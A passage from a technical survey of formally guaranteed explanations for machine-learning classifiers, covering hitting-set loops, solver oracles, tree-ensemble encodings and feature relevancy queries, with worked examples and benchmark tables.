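Ignatiev and colleagues also tried a larger problem, MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 features, one for each of its 28 × 28 pixels. The networks had 15 or 20 hidden units and only had to tell two digits apart, such as 1 and 3. Deletion search took about 53 seconds per explanation with MILP, but with SMT it finished none within an hour. The minimum-size search found no explanation within an hour with any of the solvers.

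The subset-minimal explanations contained 64 per cent of the pixels on average, or about 500, and which pixels they kept depended on the order of deletion. When the algorithm started at the top left corner and worked downwards, it removed the top of the image and kept the bottom. The result is logically correct, but it gives a person little idea of why the network classified the image as a 1. Starting with the pixels farthest from the centre, or with the dark ones, gave explanations that Ignatiev and colleagues consider more reasonable. A minimum-size explanation would not depend on the deletion order, although there may be several.

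### Expensive calls or too many rounds

The loop's running time depends on how long each oracle call takes and how many rounds the loop needs. The paper does not report the number of rounds, but its timings allow a rough estimate. On hepatitis, deletion search makes 19 calls, one per feature, in 0.06 seconds, and the minimum-size search takes as long as about 900 such calls. The same calculation gives about 31 calls on voting, 209 on cleve and 78 on cleveland, although cleve and cleveland both have 13 features. These estimates are crude, because they include the time for hitting sets and because some candidates are harder to check than others. Still, they suggest that the number of rounds varies greatly between models of similar size.

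Changing the oracle mainly affects how long each call takes. On cleve, deletion search took 3.32 seconds per sample with SMT and 0.32 with MILP, and the minimum-size search finished in time only with MILP. Faster solvers built for neural networks already existed in 2019, but Ignatiev and colleagues did not test them because the explanation procedure needs an oracle that can add and remove constraints between calls without restarting.

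For MNIST, the number of rounds was probably the bigger obstacle. At 784 calls in 53 seconds, an hour would allow about 53,000 calls. But if the minimum were 400 pixels, proving that no smaller set is sufficient would require a collection of contrastive explanations that no 399 pixels can hit, and such a collection has at least 400 members. If it has exactly 400, no two of them share a pixel, and since there are only 784 pixels, they contain fewer than two each on average. So a short proof exists only if many single pixels or pairs of pixels can change the class on their own. Otherwise the contrastive explanations overlap, and the loop needs more of them, possibly far more, as in the rule with 11 out of 20 features.

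The 2019 paper's version of the loop is also poorly suited to finding small sets. It omits the reduction step and adds every feature on which the counterexample differs from v. When almost all pixels are free, nothing makes a MILP solver return a counterexample that changes only two of them.

### Finding counterexamples without the solver

Running the network once is enough to confirm a counterexample, so counterexamples can be found without a solver. Only the last round, in which no counterexample exists, requires a proof. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) uses this to speed up the loop for networks that classify short texts as positive or negative. Each word is a feature represented by five numbers, and the numbers for words outside the explanation may vary only within a fixed range around their original values.

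The basic loop often failed to finish, so La Malfa and colleagues added a routine that searches for *sparse adversarial attacks*, which flip the prediction by changing as few words as possible. The routine picks words at random, shifts the numbers that represent them in the direction that most quickly undermines the prediction, and tries again with fewer words if this works. Each attack gives the optimizer a small set to hit. The table shows the time in seconds for five texts, with a limit of two hours.

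| Text begins | Basic loop | With sparse attacks | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| "insanely hilarious" | 88 | 9 | 48 |
| "this one is not" | 115 | 10 | 0.4 |
| "this one is baaaaad" | timeout | 79 | 0.8 |
| "so your entire day" | timeout | 1,521 | 0.4 |
| "I just seen ur" | timeout | 159 | 931 |

La Malfa and colleagues chose these texts to illustrate the benefit of the attacks, so the speed-up is probably not typical. But both versions of the loop used the same network and solver, so the improvement must come from making fewer solver calls. This supports the view that the number of rounds is a major factor in the running time.

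The last column is for a different algorithm, which looks for the largest set of words that can vary without changing the class. The remaining words form a minimum-size explanation. This algorithm was faster on average than the hitting set loop for all three ranges of variation tested, taking 8 seconds against 64 for the narrowest and 2,540 against 3,563 for the widest. The hitting set loop is therefore not always the best exact method, though times varied so much from text to text that these averages are a poor guide to how long a new text will take.

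The largest text networks had about 20,000 parameters, close to the size of the 2019 MNIST networks, which have about 15,700 weights between their 784 inputs and 20 hidden units. The main differences are that explanations of the text networks were chosen from at most 100 words and that the words could vary only a little. La Malfa and colleagues argue that, without the limit on variation, most explanations of their networks would consist of the whole text. If so, computing the minimum faster would not make such explanations more useful.

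### Bounds from above and below

Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, gave up on the exact minimum and instead computed an interval that contains it. They ran two searches in parallel. One is deletion search, which provides an upper bound because the set it has reached at any time is sufficient. The other looks for small contrastive explanations and derives a lower bound from them:

1. For each feature, an oracle call tests whether changing that feature alone can alter the class. Every sufficient set must contain all features for which the answer is yes.
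2. For each pair of the remaining features, a call tests whether changing both can alter the class. Every sufficient set must contain at least one feature from each such pair.
3. The lower bound is the number of features from step 1 plus the size of a smallest set that hits all pairs from step 2.

The two numbers can be added because the pairs contain no features from step 1. On the toy instance, no single feature can change the class, and step 2 finds all six contrastive explanations. A smallest set that hits all six has two features, so the lower bound is 2, which is the true minimum. If deletion search returns {3,4,5}, that set is at most 3/2 times as large as the minimum.

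This is the same lower-bound argument as in the hitting set loop, but each solver call is much faster. Bassan and Katz observe that a solver slows down as more features become free, because the search space grows. The hitting set loop starts with every feature free, whereas here at most two are free at a time. The number of calls is also known in advance. An MNIST image needs 784 calls for single pixels and up to 306,936 for pairs.

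The method is weak when contrastive explanations are large, because only small ones raise the lower bound. For the rule with 11 out of 20 features, which has no small contrastive explanations, the bound stays at 0. Bassan and Katz point out that the method extends to sets of three or more features, but the number of calls then grows quickly. They expect small sets to be common in neural networks, which are known to be sensitive to changes in single pixels.

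Their networks had two hidden layers, with 30 and 10 units, and distinguished all ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. The oracle was Marabou, a solver built for neural networks. For each collection, they explained the 100 images on which the network was least confident, with an hour for each image. After the hour, the explanations for MNIST were on average at most 1.61 times as large as the minimum. The corresponding figure for Fashion-MNIST was 1.19 in the main text and 1.23 in the appendix.

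On these images, a user who accepts the result of deletion search gives up at most 61 per cent in size on average, and possibly much less. This agrees with the small gaps in the 2019 experiments, but only 16 per cent of the MNIST runs finished within the hour, so many of the sets could still have shrunk. The choice of images probably also raised the lower bound, because changing one pixel is more likely to change the result when the network is barely confident.

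Bassan and Katz also reduced the number of calls that deletion search needs. When freeing a feature produces a counterexample, their algorithm sets the features already freed to their values in that counterexample, then tests whether changing any other single feature alters the class. If so, that feature has to stay in the explanation. These calls are fast because only one feature is free. When many features seem removable, the algorithm tries to drop a block of them with one call. Compared with their reimplementation of the 2019 method, which also used Marabou, the new version settled 40.4 per cent more features within the hour and produced sets that were 9.7 per cent smaller.

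Treating each group of neighbouring pixels as one feature saved far more time. The ratios in the table show how much larger, on average, the explanation can be than the minimum, measured in single pixels or whole groups.

| Images | Features | Finished within an hour | Average seconds | Ratio, single pixels | Ratio, whole groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | pixels | 16% | 3,264.5 | 1.61 | n/a |
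| MNIST | groups | 100% | 115.3 | 5.13 | 1.49 |
| Fashion-MNIST | pixels | 100% | 140.8 | 1.23 | n/a |
| Fashion-MNIST | groups | 100% | 119.6 | 1.62 | 1.15 |

Grouping pixels leaves fewer features to test and fewer sets to choose from, but an explanation has to include a whole group even if it needs only one pixel from it. On MNIST, an explanation may therefore contain five times as many pixels as necessary. Bassan and Katz nevertheless found explanations made of groups easier to understand.

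### Since 2022

In his 2026 talk, Marques-Silva sees "no observable improvements" since 2019 in computing plain explanations of neural networks, by which he means subset-minimal explanations that hold for all inputs. He co-authored the 2019 paper, and his judgement is somewhat harsh, since Bassan and Katz report faster results on this task. His judgement is fairer on scale, because their networks had 40 hidden units instead of 20 and most of the MNIST runs timed out. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) again removes features one at a time while the free ones range over their full intervals, and aims to improve on the 2019 approach.

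His remark concerns the easier query, finding a subset-minimal explanation. Minimum-size search uses the same kind of oracle call and usually needs many more, so slow progress on the easier query limits it too.

Marques-Silva notes that researchers have turned to explanations that hold only within some distance of the instance. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) computes such explanations with modern network verifiers, but they are only subset-minimal. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) describe their method as the first to scale to large networks while reducing the size of explanations. It computes guaranteed bounds on the network's outputs and uses them to discard many features, without depending on the order in which features are considered. Because these bounds can be looser than the true range, an explanation may keep features that an exact check would remove, so they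 also measure how far it could be from a subset-minimal one. That distance does not indicate the minimum size.

Faster verifiers would shorten each call in the hitting set loop, but they would not reduce the number of contrastive explanations needed to prove minimality. On models with hundreds of features, the loop also needs small counterexamples and a fast way to compute hitting sets.

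## 2021 to 2026: tree ensembles, other models and stronger hitting-set engines

Decision trees are much easier to translate into clauses than neural networks. A tree only compares features with fixed thresholds, so two inputs that fall between the same thresholds on every feature get the same class. If the trees in an ensemble compare petal length with 2.45, 3, 4.75 and 4.85, the solver only has to distinguish five intervals. *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) introduces a Boolean variable for each threshold and clauses that link every path through a tree to the vote at its end. For a random forest in which each tree has one vote, a counting constraint then requires another class to win.

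Deletion search is fast with this encoding. The tested forests had 100 trees each. For one trained on biodegradation data with 41 features, the encoding had about 11,000 variables and 24,000 clauses, and a subset-minimal explanation took 0.29 seconds to find and contained 16.8 features on average. For one trained on thyroid data with 21 features, an explanation took 0.13 seconds and contained 2.1 features on average.

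Minimum-size explanations still cannot be computed in practice for most forests. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) reports an attempt to compute them for 250 predictions from each of 15 datasets, with a limit of 600 seconds per prediction. The computation finished for ten predictions, all from the same dataset.

### Majoritary reasons

The paper instead used a different kind of explanation, the *majoritary reason*. This is a set of features that, when fixed at their values in v, forces more than half of the trees to vote for class c, and that stops doing so if any one feature is removed. The forest chooses c whenever more than half of its trees vote for c, so every majoritary reason is a sufficient set.

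A program can check a candidate majoritary reason one tree at a time, using the linear-time test for single decision trees. Deletion search therefore finds a majoritary reason in polynomial time, without a solver.

The drawback is that this check overlooks cases where trees compensate for each other. Suppose a forest has n binary features and three trees, and the instance is all ones:

- Tree A votes for class 1 when all n features are 1.
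- Tree B votes for class 1 when feature 1 is 1 and at least one other feature is 0.
- Tree C always votes for class 1.

As long as feature 1 is 1, tree C and exactly one of A and B vote for class 1, so {1} is sufficient. But a majoritary reason has to force two particular trees to vote for class 1. Tree B votes for class 0 on the instance itself, so those two can only be A and C, and forcing A takes all n features. The paper proves in general that, with three or more trees, every majoritary reason can have arbitrarily many more features than any subset-minimal explanation.

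Because candidates are easy to check, deciding whether there is a majoritary reason with at most k features is only NP-complete, and a MaxSAT solver can search for a smallest one. The encoding is a hitting set problem whose sets are all known in advance. Each leaf of the wrong class contributes the set of features whose values in v conflict with the path to that leaf. Fixing any of these features to its value in v makes the leaf unreachable.

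The solver also has to choose which trees to force. It has a selector s_i for each feature and a variable for each tree, such as y_A, which is true when the selected features must force tree A. More than half of the tree variables must be true. For n = 2, the other hard clauses in the example are:

> tree A: (not y_A or s1), (not y_A or s2)
>
> tree B: (not y_B or s1), (not y_B)

Tree C has no leaf of class 0, so it adds no clauses. The clause (not y_B) comes from the path that the instance takes through tree B, which no selection can block. The solver must therefore set y_A and the variable for tree C to true, which gives {1,2}. The number of these clauses is at most the number of leaves in the forest, while the list of contrastive explanations can be exponentially long.

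The solver found the smallest majoritary reasons within the time limit on a small dataset of 215 students with 13 features, using a forest of 25 trees. On the larger gisette dataset, which contains images of the digits 4 and 9 with 5,000 features, it found none in 600 seconds for a forest of 85 trees. The paper therefore used the hitting-set solver LMHS to produce better and better solutions until time ran out. Each intermediate solution is a sufficient set, and even after 10 seconds these sets were significantly smaller than the subset-minimal explanations for the same predictions.

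This helps answer the question of whether minimization saves much when there are many features, which the 2019 experiments on small neural networks left open. The minimum cannot be larger than any sufficient set, so on gisette it must be significantly smaller than what a standard search for a subset-minimal explanation returns. Nobody has computed the minimum, so it is unknown how much smaller it is.

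The majoritary reasons from deletion search were usually slightly smaller than subset-minimal explanations too. This comparison is probably biased towards the majoritary reasons, because the program kept the smallest result from 50 random deletion orders, and the paper mentions no such repetition for subset-minimal explanations. A majoritary reason may contain features that the forest does not need, but these are easy to remove afterwards by running ordinary deletion search on it with a SAT solver.

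### Boosted trees and incremental MaxSAT

In a boosted tree model, each tree returns a score for one class, and the model predicts the class with the highest total. Izza and colleagues give an example with two trees for each of three species of iris. For one flower with a petal length of 1.4, the totals are 0.723 for setosa, −0.404 for versicolor and −0.416 for virginica. Fixing the petal length alone guarantees a prediction of setosa, because setosa's total stays at 0.723 and virginica's at −0.416, while versicolor's can rise to at most 0.641.

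SAT solvers are bad at comparing such sums. In 2022, Ignatiev and colleagues moved the comparison into the objective of a MaxSAT problem, much as MaxHS moves arithmetic out of the SAT solver. The hard clauses describe the trees and fix the candidate features. For each rival class, the solver maximizes that class's total minus the total of class c. If the maximum is negative for every rival, the candidate is sufficient.

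With K classes, one such check can take K − 1 MaxSAT calls, and deletion search makes a check for every feature. These calls differ only in which features are fixed, so the program uses *incremental* MaxSAT, creating one solver per rival class and keeping it for the whole run. The solver stores each unsatisfiable core with the feature values it depends on. When a later call fixes the same values, the core still holds, and reusing it saves a SAT call.

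The program also saves time by ending a call once the solver proves that the maximum is negative or finds an input with a non-negative difference, since only the sign of the maximum matters. The 2026 paper adds the rule that rival classes with recent counterexamples are tested first, because counterexamples found in the search for a contrastive explanation tend to come from only two or three classes.

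The paper also describes the hitting set loop for minimum-size explanations of tree ensembles. The loop runs the same kind of check on one candidate after another, so it should also benefit from the stored cores.

### Smallest contrastive explanations

Computing a smallest contrastive explanation does not require such a loop, because the query has only one kind of quantifier. Izza and colleagues swap the objective and the constraint of the sufficiency check. The solver minimizes the number of changed features, and a hard constraint requires the rival class's total to exceed class c's.

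In the iris example, petal length is the only contrastive explanation. Raising it to 4 and leaving the other measurements unchanged gives versicolor a score of −0.067, ahead of setosa (−0.415) and virginica (−0.416).

If there are more than two classes, the program can solve one problem per rival class and keep the smallest result, and it can require each new solution to be smaller than the best so far. Alternatively, it can combine the problems into one by adding variables that choose the rival class.

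The swap makes the sum a hard constraint again, so the solver must handle the comparison. For boosted trees, Izza and colleagues suggest either translating the sum into clauses for a MaxSAT solver or using a *pseudo-Boolean* solver, which works directly with weighted sums of Boolean variables. Random forests with one vote per tree need only a count of votes, which is simpler to express.

Minimizing the size of contrastive explanations may help little, at least for forests like those tested. Subset-minimal ones averaged 1.3 features for the thyroid data and 4.5 for the biodegradation data, where guaranteeing the class took far more features, 16.8 on average.

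### Most general explanations

An explanation with few features can still be very narrow. "Age 65 and weight 85" applies only to people of exactly that age and weight, although the classifier may treat many others the same way. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) replaces the single values with ranges. An *inflated explanation* gives each feature an interval containing its value in v, and guarantees class c for every input inside all the intervals. The intervals form a box in the input space, which must be maximal, meaning that no interval can grow without letting in a counterexample.

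Several boxes can meet this condition, just as an instance can have several subset-minimal explanations. In *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (2025), Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues look for the box with the largest volume. For each feature, they compute the share of its possible values that the interval covers, and the volume is the product of these shares. An unused feature has a share of 1. MaxSAT solvers maximize sums, so the objective is the logarithm of the volume, which is the sum of the logarithms of the shares.

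The query still has the form "there is a box such that, for all inputs inside it, the class is c". Finding a minimum-size explanation of a model with binary features is a special case of finding the largest box, because fixing a binary feature halves the box, so the largest box is the one with the fewest fixed features. Finding the largest box is therefore at least as hard. *Finding Minimum-Cost Explanations for Predictions made by Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom, Karlsson and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2023) covers another generalization for the same models, in which explanations have costs.

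Izza and colleagues adapt the hitting set loop to boxes. One of their examples is a classifier that predicts a high risk of disease for people aged at least 60 who weigh at least 80. Ages range from 20 to 80 and weights from 50 to 150, and the instance has age 65 and weight 85. A possible run looks like this:

| Round | Largest box not yet ruled out | Volume | Counterexample | New constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
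| 1 | all inputs | 100% | age 30, weight 60 | age at least 60, or weight at least 80 |
| 2 | weight at least 80 | 70% | age 30, weight 100 | age at least 60 |
| 3 | age at least 60 | 33% | age 70, weight 60 | weight at least 80 |
| 4 | age at least 60, weight at least 80 | 23% | none | |

The first candidate without a counterexample is the largest correct box, for the same reason as with minimum-size explanations. The number of rounds can now grow exponentially with the number of intervals per feature as well as with the number of features.

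The optimizer has to choose an interval for each feature, and Izza and colleagues compare three ways of expressing that choice.

- The simplest MaxSAT encoding has one variable for every interval a feature could have. For petal width with thresholds 0.75, 1.55 and 1.65, and an instance with the value 0.2, the intervals run from 0 to 0.75, 1.55, 1.65 or the maximum. Ruling out a counterexample with petal width 0.8 means forbidding three of the four.
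- A second MaxSAT encoding adds variables for the lower and upper bounds of each interval. A single variable then rules out the same counterexample: "the upper bound is at most 0.75".
- The integer-programming encoding writes the clauses of the second encoding as linear inequalities and passes them to Gurobi, a commercial solver.

They tested 25 predictions from each of 12 datasets with 3 to 21 numerical features, allowing 900 seconds per prediction. For random forests, the simple MaxSAT encoding timed out on 68 of the 300 predictions, and the encoding with bounds timed out on 34. Gurobi solved all 300, in 33 seconds on average. The table shows averages for seven of the datasets. An "ordinary box" is an inflated explanation that cannot grow any further but may not be the largest.

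| Dataset | Features | Volume, ordinary box | Volume, largest box | Rounds | Seconds with Gurobi | Timeouts, MaxSAT with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 6 | 52.4% | 53.6% | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| ann-thyroid | 21 | 2.6% | 8.9% | 7.3 | 2.2 | 0 |
| bupa | 6 | 0.4% | 4.2% | 18.6 | 13.0 | 0 |
| banknote | 4 | 11.8% | 24.1% | 8.3 | 21.0 | 1 |
| ecoli | 7 | 3.2% | 7.2% | 19.7 | 54.2 | 2 |
| appendicitis | 7 | 5.3% | 18.4% | 62.7 | 97.2 | 11 |
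| wine-recog | 13 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 140.7 | 196.1 | 20 |

The optimizer seems to account for most of the running time. On the appendicitis dataset, computing an ordinary box takes 0.16 seconds, including all its checks for counterexamples, but a single round of the loop takes about 1.5 seconds. This agrees with the 2016 experiments on abduction, in which computing hitting sets was the main bottleneck.

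The gain in volume is at least twofold on half of the datasets and much larger for some individual predictions, up to about 6,000-fold on one thyroid dataset. The largest box sometimes uses more features than the ordinary box. On the lupus dataset, it uses 1.8 features on average and the ordinary box uses 1.4. On wine-recog, the ordinary box restricts 11.2 of the 13 features and the largest box only 4.3, although Izza and colleagues describe the numbers of features as consistently close.

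Volume is also an imperfect measure of how widely an explanation applies, because it counts every combination of values equally, however unlikely. Izza and colleagues offer an alternative that measures each interval by the share of training data within it. This accounts for how common the values are, but it still multiplies the shares as if the features were independent.

For boosted trees, they report results only with Gurobi. The average time ranged from 0.2 seconds on the car dataset to 84 seconds on ecoli. Even an ordinary box took 7 seconds on ecoli, because the checks are slower. All of these datasets are small, and Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva still name poor scalability as the downside of formal explanations.

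### Explanations from a table of samples

A more drastic simplification replaces "for all inputs" with "for all rows of a table". The table might hold the training data and the class the model gives each row. A set of features then counts as an explanation if every row that agrees with v on those features has class c.

This reduces the query to a single hitting set problem. Each row of a different class from v gives the set of features on which it differs from v, and an explanation must hit all these sets. There are at most as many sets as rows, and all of them can be computed from the table at the start, so one MaxSAT call finds a smallest explanation. The method works for any type of model because it uses only the model's outputs. The query is in NP because a candidate can be checked by going through the table. It is still NP-hard because any collection of sets can arise from some table.

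For the toy classifier, suppose the table contains three rows of class 0:

| Row | Features that differ from v |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1) | {2,4} |
| (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1) | {1,5} |
| (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0) | {2,3,6} |

No single feature hits all three sets, but both {1,2} and {2,5} do, so the solver may return either. Only {1,2} is sufficient, because an input missing from the table, (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1), agrees with v on features 2 and 5 but gets class 0. An explanation computed from samples holds for every input in the table but may be false for the next applicant.

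Every sufficient set for the full query must also hit the sets from the table, so the size of a smallest explanation from samples is still a lower bound on the size of a minimum-size explanation. In the example, the bound is 2, which is the true minimum. The hitting set loop could therefore start with the sets from a table instead of an empty list, which would save the solver calls needed to find its first counterexamples.

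### Explaining the steps of a puzzle

The loop can also explain conclusions that do not come from a classifier, such as the steps in solving a logic puzzle. Someone stuck on a puzzle wants to see one new fact at a time, derived from as few clues as possible. A fact follows from the clues if its negation contradicts them, so the simplest derivation uses a smallest set of clues that contradicts the negated fact.

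The program should also choose which fact to derive next. It could solve a separate problem for each remaining fact, or add all the negated facts at once and look for a smallest contradictory set among them and the clues. The second approach fails without a further condition. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cy each have a different pet, and one clue is that Bob has the cat. "Ann has no cat" and "Cy has no cat" are both facts to derive. Their negations, "Ann has the cat" and "Cy has the cat", contradict each other because no two people share a pet, so finding this contradiction doesn't derive either fact.

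Gamba, Bogaerts and Guns therefore look for an *optimal constrained unsatisfiable subset*, a contradictory set that minimizes a given objective among those that satisfy a given condition. For puzzles, the set must contain exactly one negated fact. The objective can reflect how hard each clue is to use. Only the optimizer in the hitting set loop has to change, because its candidates must now meet the condition too. In the example, the loop could derive "Ann has no cat" from the clue about Bob and the rule that nobody shares a pet.

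Such conditions could also apply to explanations of classifiers. For instance, a bank might want the smallest sufficient set that includes income, or one with at most two features from an applicant's credit history. Each condition adds one constraint to the optimizer and leaves the search for counterexamples unchanged.

### Faster and more reliable optimizers

Most programs that use the hitting set method rely on a commercial integer-programming solver as the optimizer. These solvers are fast partly because they calculate with rounded numbers, but rounding errors can lead to wrong answers. Ihalainen, Vandesande and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach*, tested whether other optimizers could replace them. They used 1,786 pseudo-Boolean optimization problems from many fields, none of them explanation queries, and allowed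 one hour and 14 GB of memory for each.

They compared Gurobi with SCIP, an integer-programming solver that also has a slower exact mode, and with RoundingSat, a pseudo-Boolean solver that calculates exactly. They also added *local search*, which starts from an earlier solution and changes one variable at a time to try to find a low-weight hitting set quickly.

| Optimizer | Problems solved | With local search |
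|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 951 | 968 |
| SCIP | 913 | 917 |
| SCIP, exact mode | 762 | 806 |
| RoundingSat, best version | 716 | 735 |
| Gurobi, with RoundingSat confirming the final result | 746 | 749 |

Local search cannot prove that a hitting set is the smallest, but the loop does not need this proof in every round. For an explanation query, suppose the program has already found a sufficient set with ten features, and local search finds a hitting set with eight. If those eight features are sufficient, the upper bound improves. If not, the counterexample provides a new set to hit. The slower exact optimizer is needed only to raise the lower bound.

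The configuration in the last row of the table uses this freedom. Gurobi computes the hitting sets, and RoundingSat takes over only when the lower bound is about to reach the upper bound, which would end the run. Ihalainen and colleagues conclude that exact pseudo-Boolean reasoning can compete with exact integer programming. That holds for the runs without local search, where RoundingSat solves 746 problems and exact SCIP solves 762. With local search, exact SCIP has a clearer lead, 806 to 749.

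They checked the results and found that Gurobi had wrongly reported a solution as optimal nine times, on four problems. Even SCIP's exact mode gave four wrong results, so exact arithmetic alone does not guarantee a correct answer.

If an error of this kind occurred in an explanation query, the returned set might not be a smallest one. It would still be sufficient, because the oracle checks that separately. The risk is probably low for minimum-size explanations, since every feature has weight 1, but it may be higher for most general explanations, whose weights are logarithms.

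A more reliable safeguard is a proof that a separate program can check. In the version with RoundingSat, the optimizer and the oracle both record their steps in a single proof of the whole run. Ihalainen and colleagues describe this as the first certified version of a state-of-the-art hitting set solver. Writing the proof added a median of 10.7 per cent to the running time, and the number of solved problems fell from 746 to 741. Checking a proof took a median of about 5.9 times as long as solving the problem. The checker confirmed 712 proofs within its limit of ten hours each.

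For minimum-size explanations, part of such a certificate needs no proof from a solver. Every contrastive explanation on the optimizer's list comes with a counterexample, and running the classifier on that input confirms that a sufficient set has to hit the list entry. The optimizer must still prove that no smaller set hits the whole list, and the SAT solver must prove that the returned set is sufficient. Together they establish the same claim as the circuit that a QBF solver would have to produce.

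## 2023 to 2026: QBF solvers and a tailored loop compared on feature relevancy

Someone checking the bank's model for discrimination wants to know whether a sensitive feature such as age can be part of some explanation of a refusal. A single explanation, even the smallest, does not settle this. Deletion search, for example, may return {income, debts} or {income, age}, depending on the order in which it tries to delete features. Feature relevancy is the question of whether a target feature t occurs in at least one subset-minimal explanation.

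*Solving Explainability Queries with Quantification* (Huang, Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) motivates the query with sensitive features, saying that an explanation containing one would violate European regulations and guidelines. The query's answer is weaker evidence than this claim implies, because a bank may have a lawful reason to consider age, and a model that ignores age can still discriminate through a correlated feature such as postcode. The paper's experiment directly compares general QBF solvers with a loop of SAT calls written for this one query.

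The explanation has to be subset-minimal. Otherwise every feature would count as relevant, because the set of all features is sufficient and contains t. The same condition appears in general abduction. In an example from *Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction* (2025), the subset-minimal explanations are {w,c} and {w,s}. A fourth hypothesis, r, occurs in larger explanations such as {w,c,r}, but it is not relevant because they remain explanations without it.

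Hypothesis w is *necessary*, meaning that it occurs in every subset-minimal explanation. Necessity is much easier to decide than relevancy. To test feature t of a classifier, one fixes every other feature and checks whether the class can change. If it can, every explanation contains t. The toy instance has no necessary feature, since its explanations {1,2} and {3,4,5} share no feature.

Feature relevancy is in Sigma-2 for any model that is quick to evaluate, because one can guess a set of features that contains t and use an NP oracle to confirm that the set is a subset-minimal explanation. In 2021, Huang and others proved that the query is Sigma-2-hard for classifiers written as an "or" of terms. Random forests can express any such classifier, so relevancy is Sigma-2-complete for them too.

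### Two checks instead of m + 1

To confirm that X is a subset-minimal explanation, we check that X is sufficient and, for each feature in X, that X is no longer sufficient without it. With m features, there can be m + 1 checks. A QBF solver needs them all in one formula, with a separate copy of the classifier for each check because each concerns a different input. For a forest with 40 features, the formula could contain 41 copies.

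Huang and colleagues reduce this to two copies by proving the following:

> If X is sufficient and X without t is not, then every subset-minimal explanation inside X contains t.

Suppose some subset-minimal explanation Z inside X did not contain t. Then Z would lie inside X without t. Z is sufficient, and adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, so X without t would also be sufficient. This contradicts the assumption that X without t is not sufficient.

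X does not have to be minimal. On the toy instance with t = 3, the set {2,3,4,5,6} is sufficient and {2,4,5,6} is not, so every explanation inside the larger set contains feature 3. The only such explanation is {3,4,5}, which deletion search finds by dropping features 2 and 6.

Conversely, if t occurs in some subset-minimal explanation, that explanation passes both checks. Feature t is therefore relevant exactly when

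> there is a set X containing t such that X is sufficient and X without t is not.

Sufficiency must hold for all inputs. A single counterexample x' establishes insufficiency, so x' can be chosen together with X in the outer existential block. The whole query then has the form "there are a set X and an input x' such that for all inputs x ...".

### The query as a quantified formula

Huang and colleagues write the query as a QBF using a translation of random forests into clauses much like the one in the previous section. Each feature has one variable for each of its values or intervals, and exactly one of these variables must be true.

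Further constraints compare the votes for two classes. With T trees, class c has more votes than class r exactly when the number of trees that vote for c plus the number that do not vote for r is at least T + 1. This replaces the difference between two counts with a single count, which is easier to express in clauses. Requiring the class to stay c takes one such constraint for each other class, while requiring it to change takes only two, however many classes there are.

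The formula contains two copies of the forest, copy 0 and copy t, and three quantifier blocks:

> There are selectors s1, ..., sm such that,
>
> for all bits y that encode the feature values,
>
> there are values for all the variables inside the two copies such that
>
> - s_t is true;
> - in copy 0, feature i has the value v_i if s_i is true and the value encoded in y otherwise, and the forest outputs class c;
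> - in copy t, feature i has the value v_i if s_i is true and i is not t, and the forest outputs a class other than c.

Copy 0 encodes the condition that the selected set is sufficient, and copy t encodes the condition that it is not sufficient without t. In the toy example with t = 3, selecting {3,4,5} makes the formula true because copy 0 gives class 1 for every value of y, and copy t can give class 0 if features 1 and 3 are set to 0.

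Features with more than two values need several bits. In the paper's example, feature 3 has the values 0, 1 and 2, so it gets two bits, which have four combinations. The unused combination lets the "there is" player choose the feature's value. This does no harm, because the other three combinations already test every value.

The third block is needed only for the auxiliary variables, as in the minimum-size query of the first section. Huang and colleagues also negate the query to get a version with exactly two blocks. This version is true if, for every set X containing t, either X has a counterexample or X without t is sufficient. The auxiliary variables now fit into the inner "there is" block along with the counterexample. If the solver returns "false", t is relevant.

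### A loop with two kinds of clause

The tailored algorithm uses the same two checks but searches for candidates without using the forest. H, a list of clauses over the selectors, describes the sets the loop has not yet ruled out.

```
input: instance v with class c, target feature t

H := (s_t)
repeat:
    find a set P that satisfies H                   (SAT call)
    if there is none, return "irrelevant"
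    if P is not sufficient:                         (SAT call)
        add to H: "select a feature outside P"
    else if P without t is not sufficient:          (SAT call)
        return "relevant" and P
    else:
        add to H: "leave out a feature of P other than t"
```

A candidate P can fail in two ways. If P is not sufficient, no subset of P is either, so the next candidate must contain a feature that P lacks, as in the loop for minimum-size explanations. If P is still sufficient without t, the same is true of every superset of P, because adding features cannot make t indispensable. The next candidate must therefore lack some feature of P.

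Shorter clauses rule out more sets. After the first kind of failure, the algorithm can reduce the features outside P to a contrastive explanation by deletion. After the second, it can reduce P without t to a subset-minimal explanation. It can also shorten the second clause with less computation by using the unsatisfiable core from the sufficiency check, which identifies the fixed features used in the solver's proof.

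With both reductions in place, a run on the toy instance for t = 3 can look like this:

| Round | Candidate P | Sufficient | Sufficient without 3 | Clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {3} | no | | s1 or s4 |
| 2 | {1,3} | no | | s2 or s4 |
| 3 | {1,2,3} | yes | yes | not s1 or not s2 |
| 4 | {3,4} | no | | s1 or s5 |
| 5 | {3,4,5} | yes | no | |

In round 3, the loop finds a sufficient set that contains feature 3 but would still be sufficient without it. The new clause forbids selecting features 1 and 2 together, so the search moves to the other half of the rule. In round 5, {3,4,5} passes both checks, so feature 3 is relevant.

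For t = 6, the feature that the rule ignores, the run is longer:

| Round | Candidate P | Sufficient | Sufficient without 6 | Clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {6} | no | | s1 or s3 |
| 2 | {1,6} | no | | s2 or s3 |
| 3 | {1,2,6} | yes | yes | not s1 or not s2 |
| 4 | {3,6} | no | | s1 or s4 |
| 5 | {3,4,6} | no | | s1 or s5 |
| 6 | {3,4,5,6} | yes | yes | not s3 or not s4 or not s5 |
| 7 | {1,3,6} | no | | s2 or s4 |
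| 8 | {1,3,4,6} | no | | s2 or s5 |
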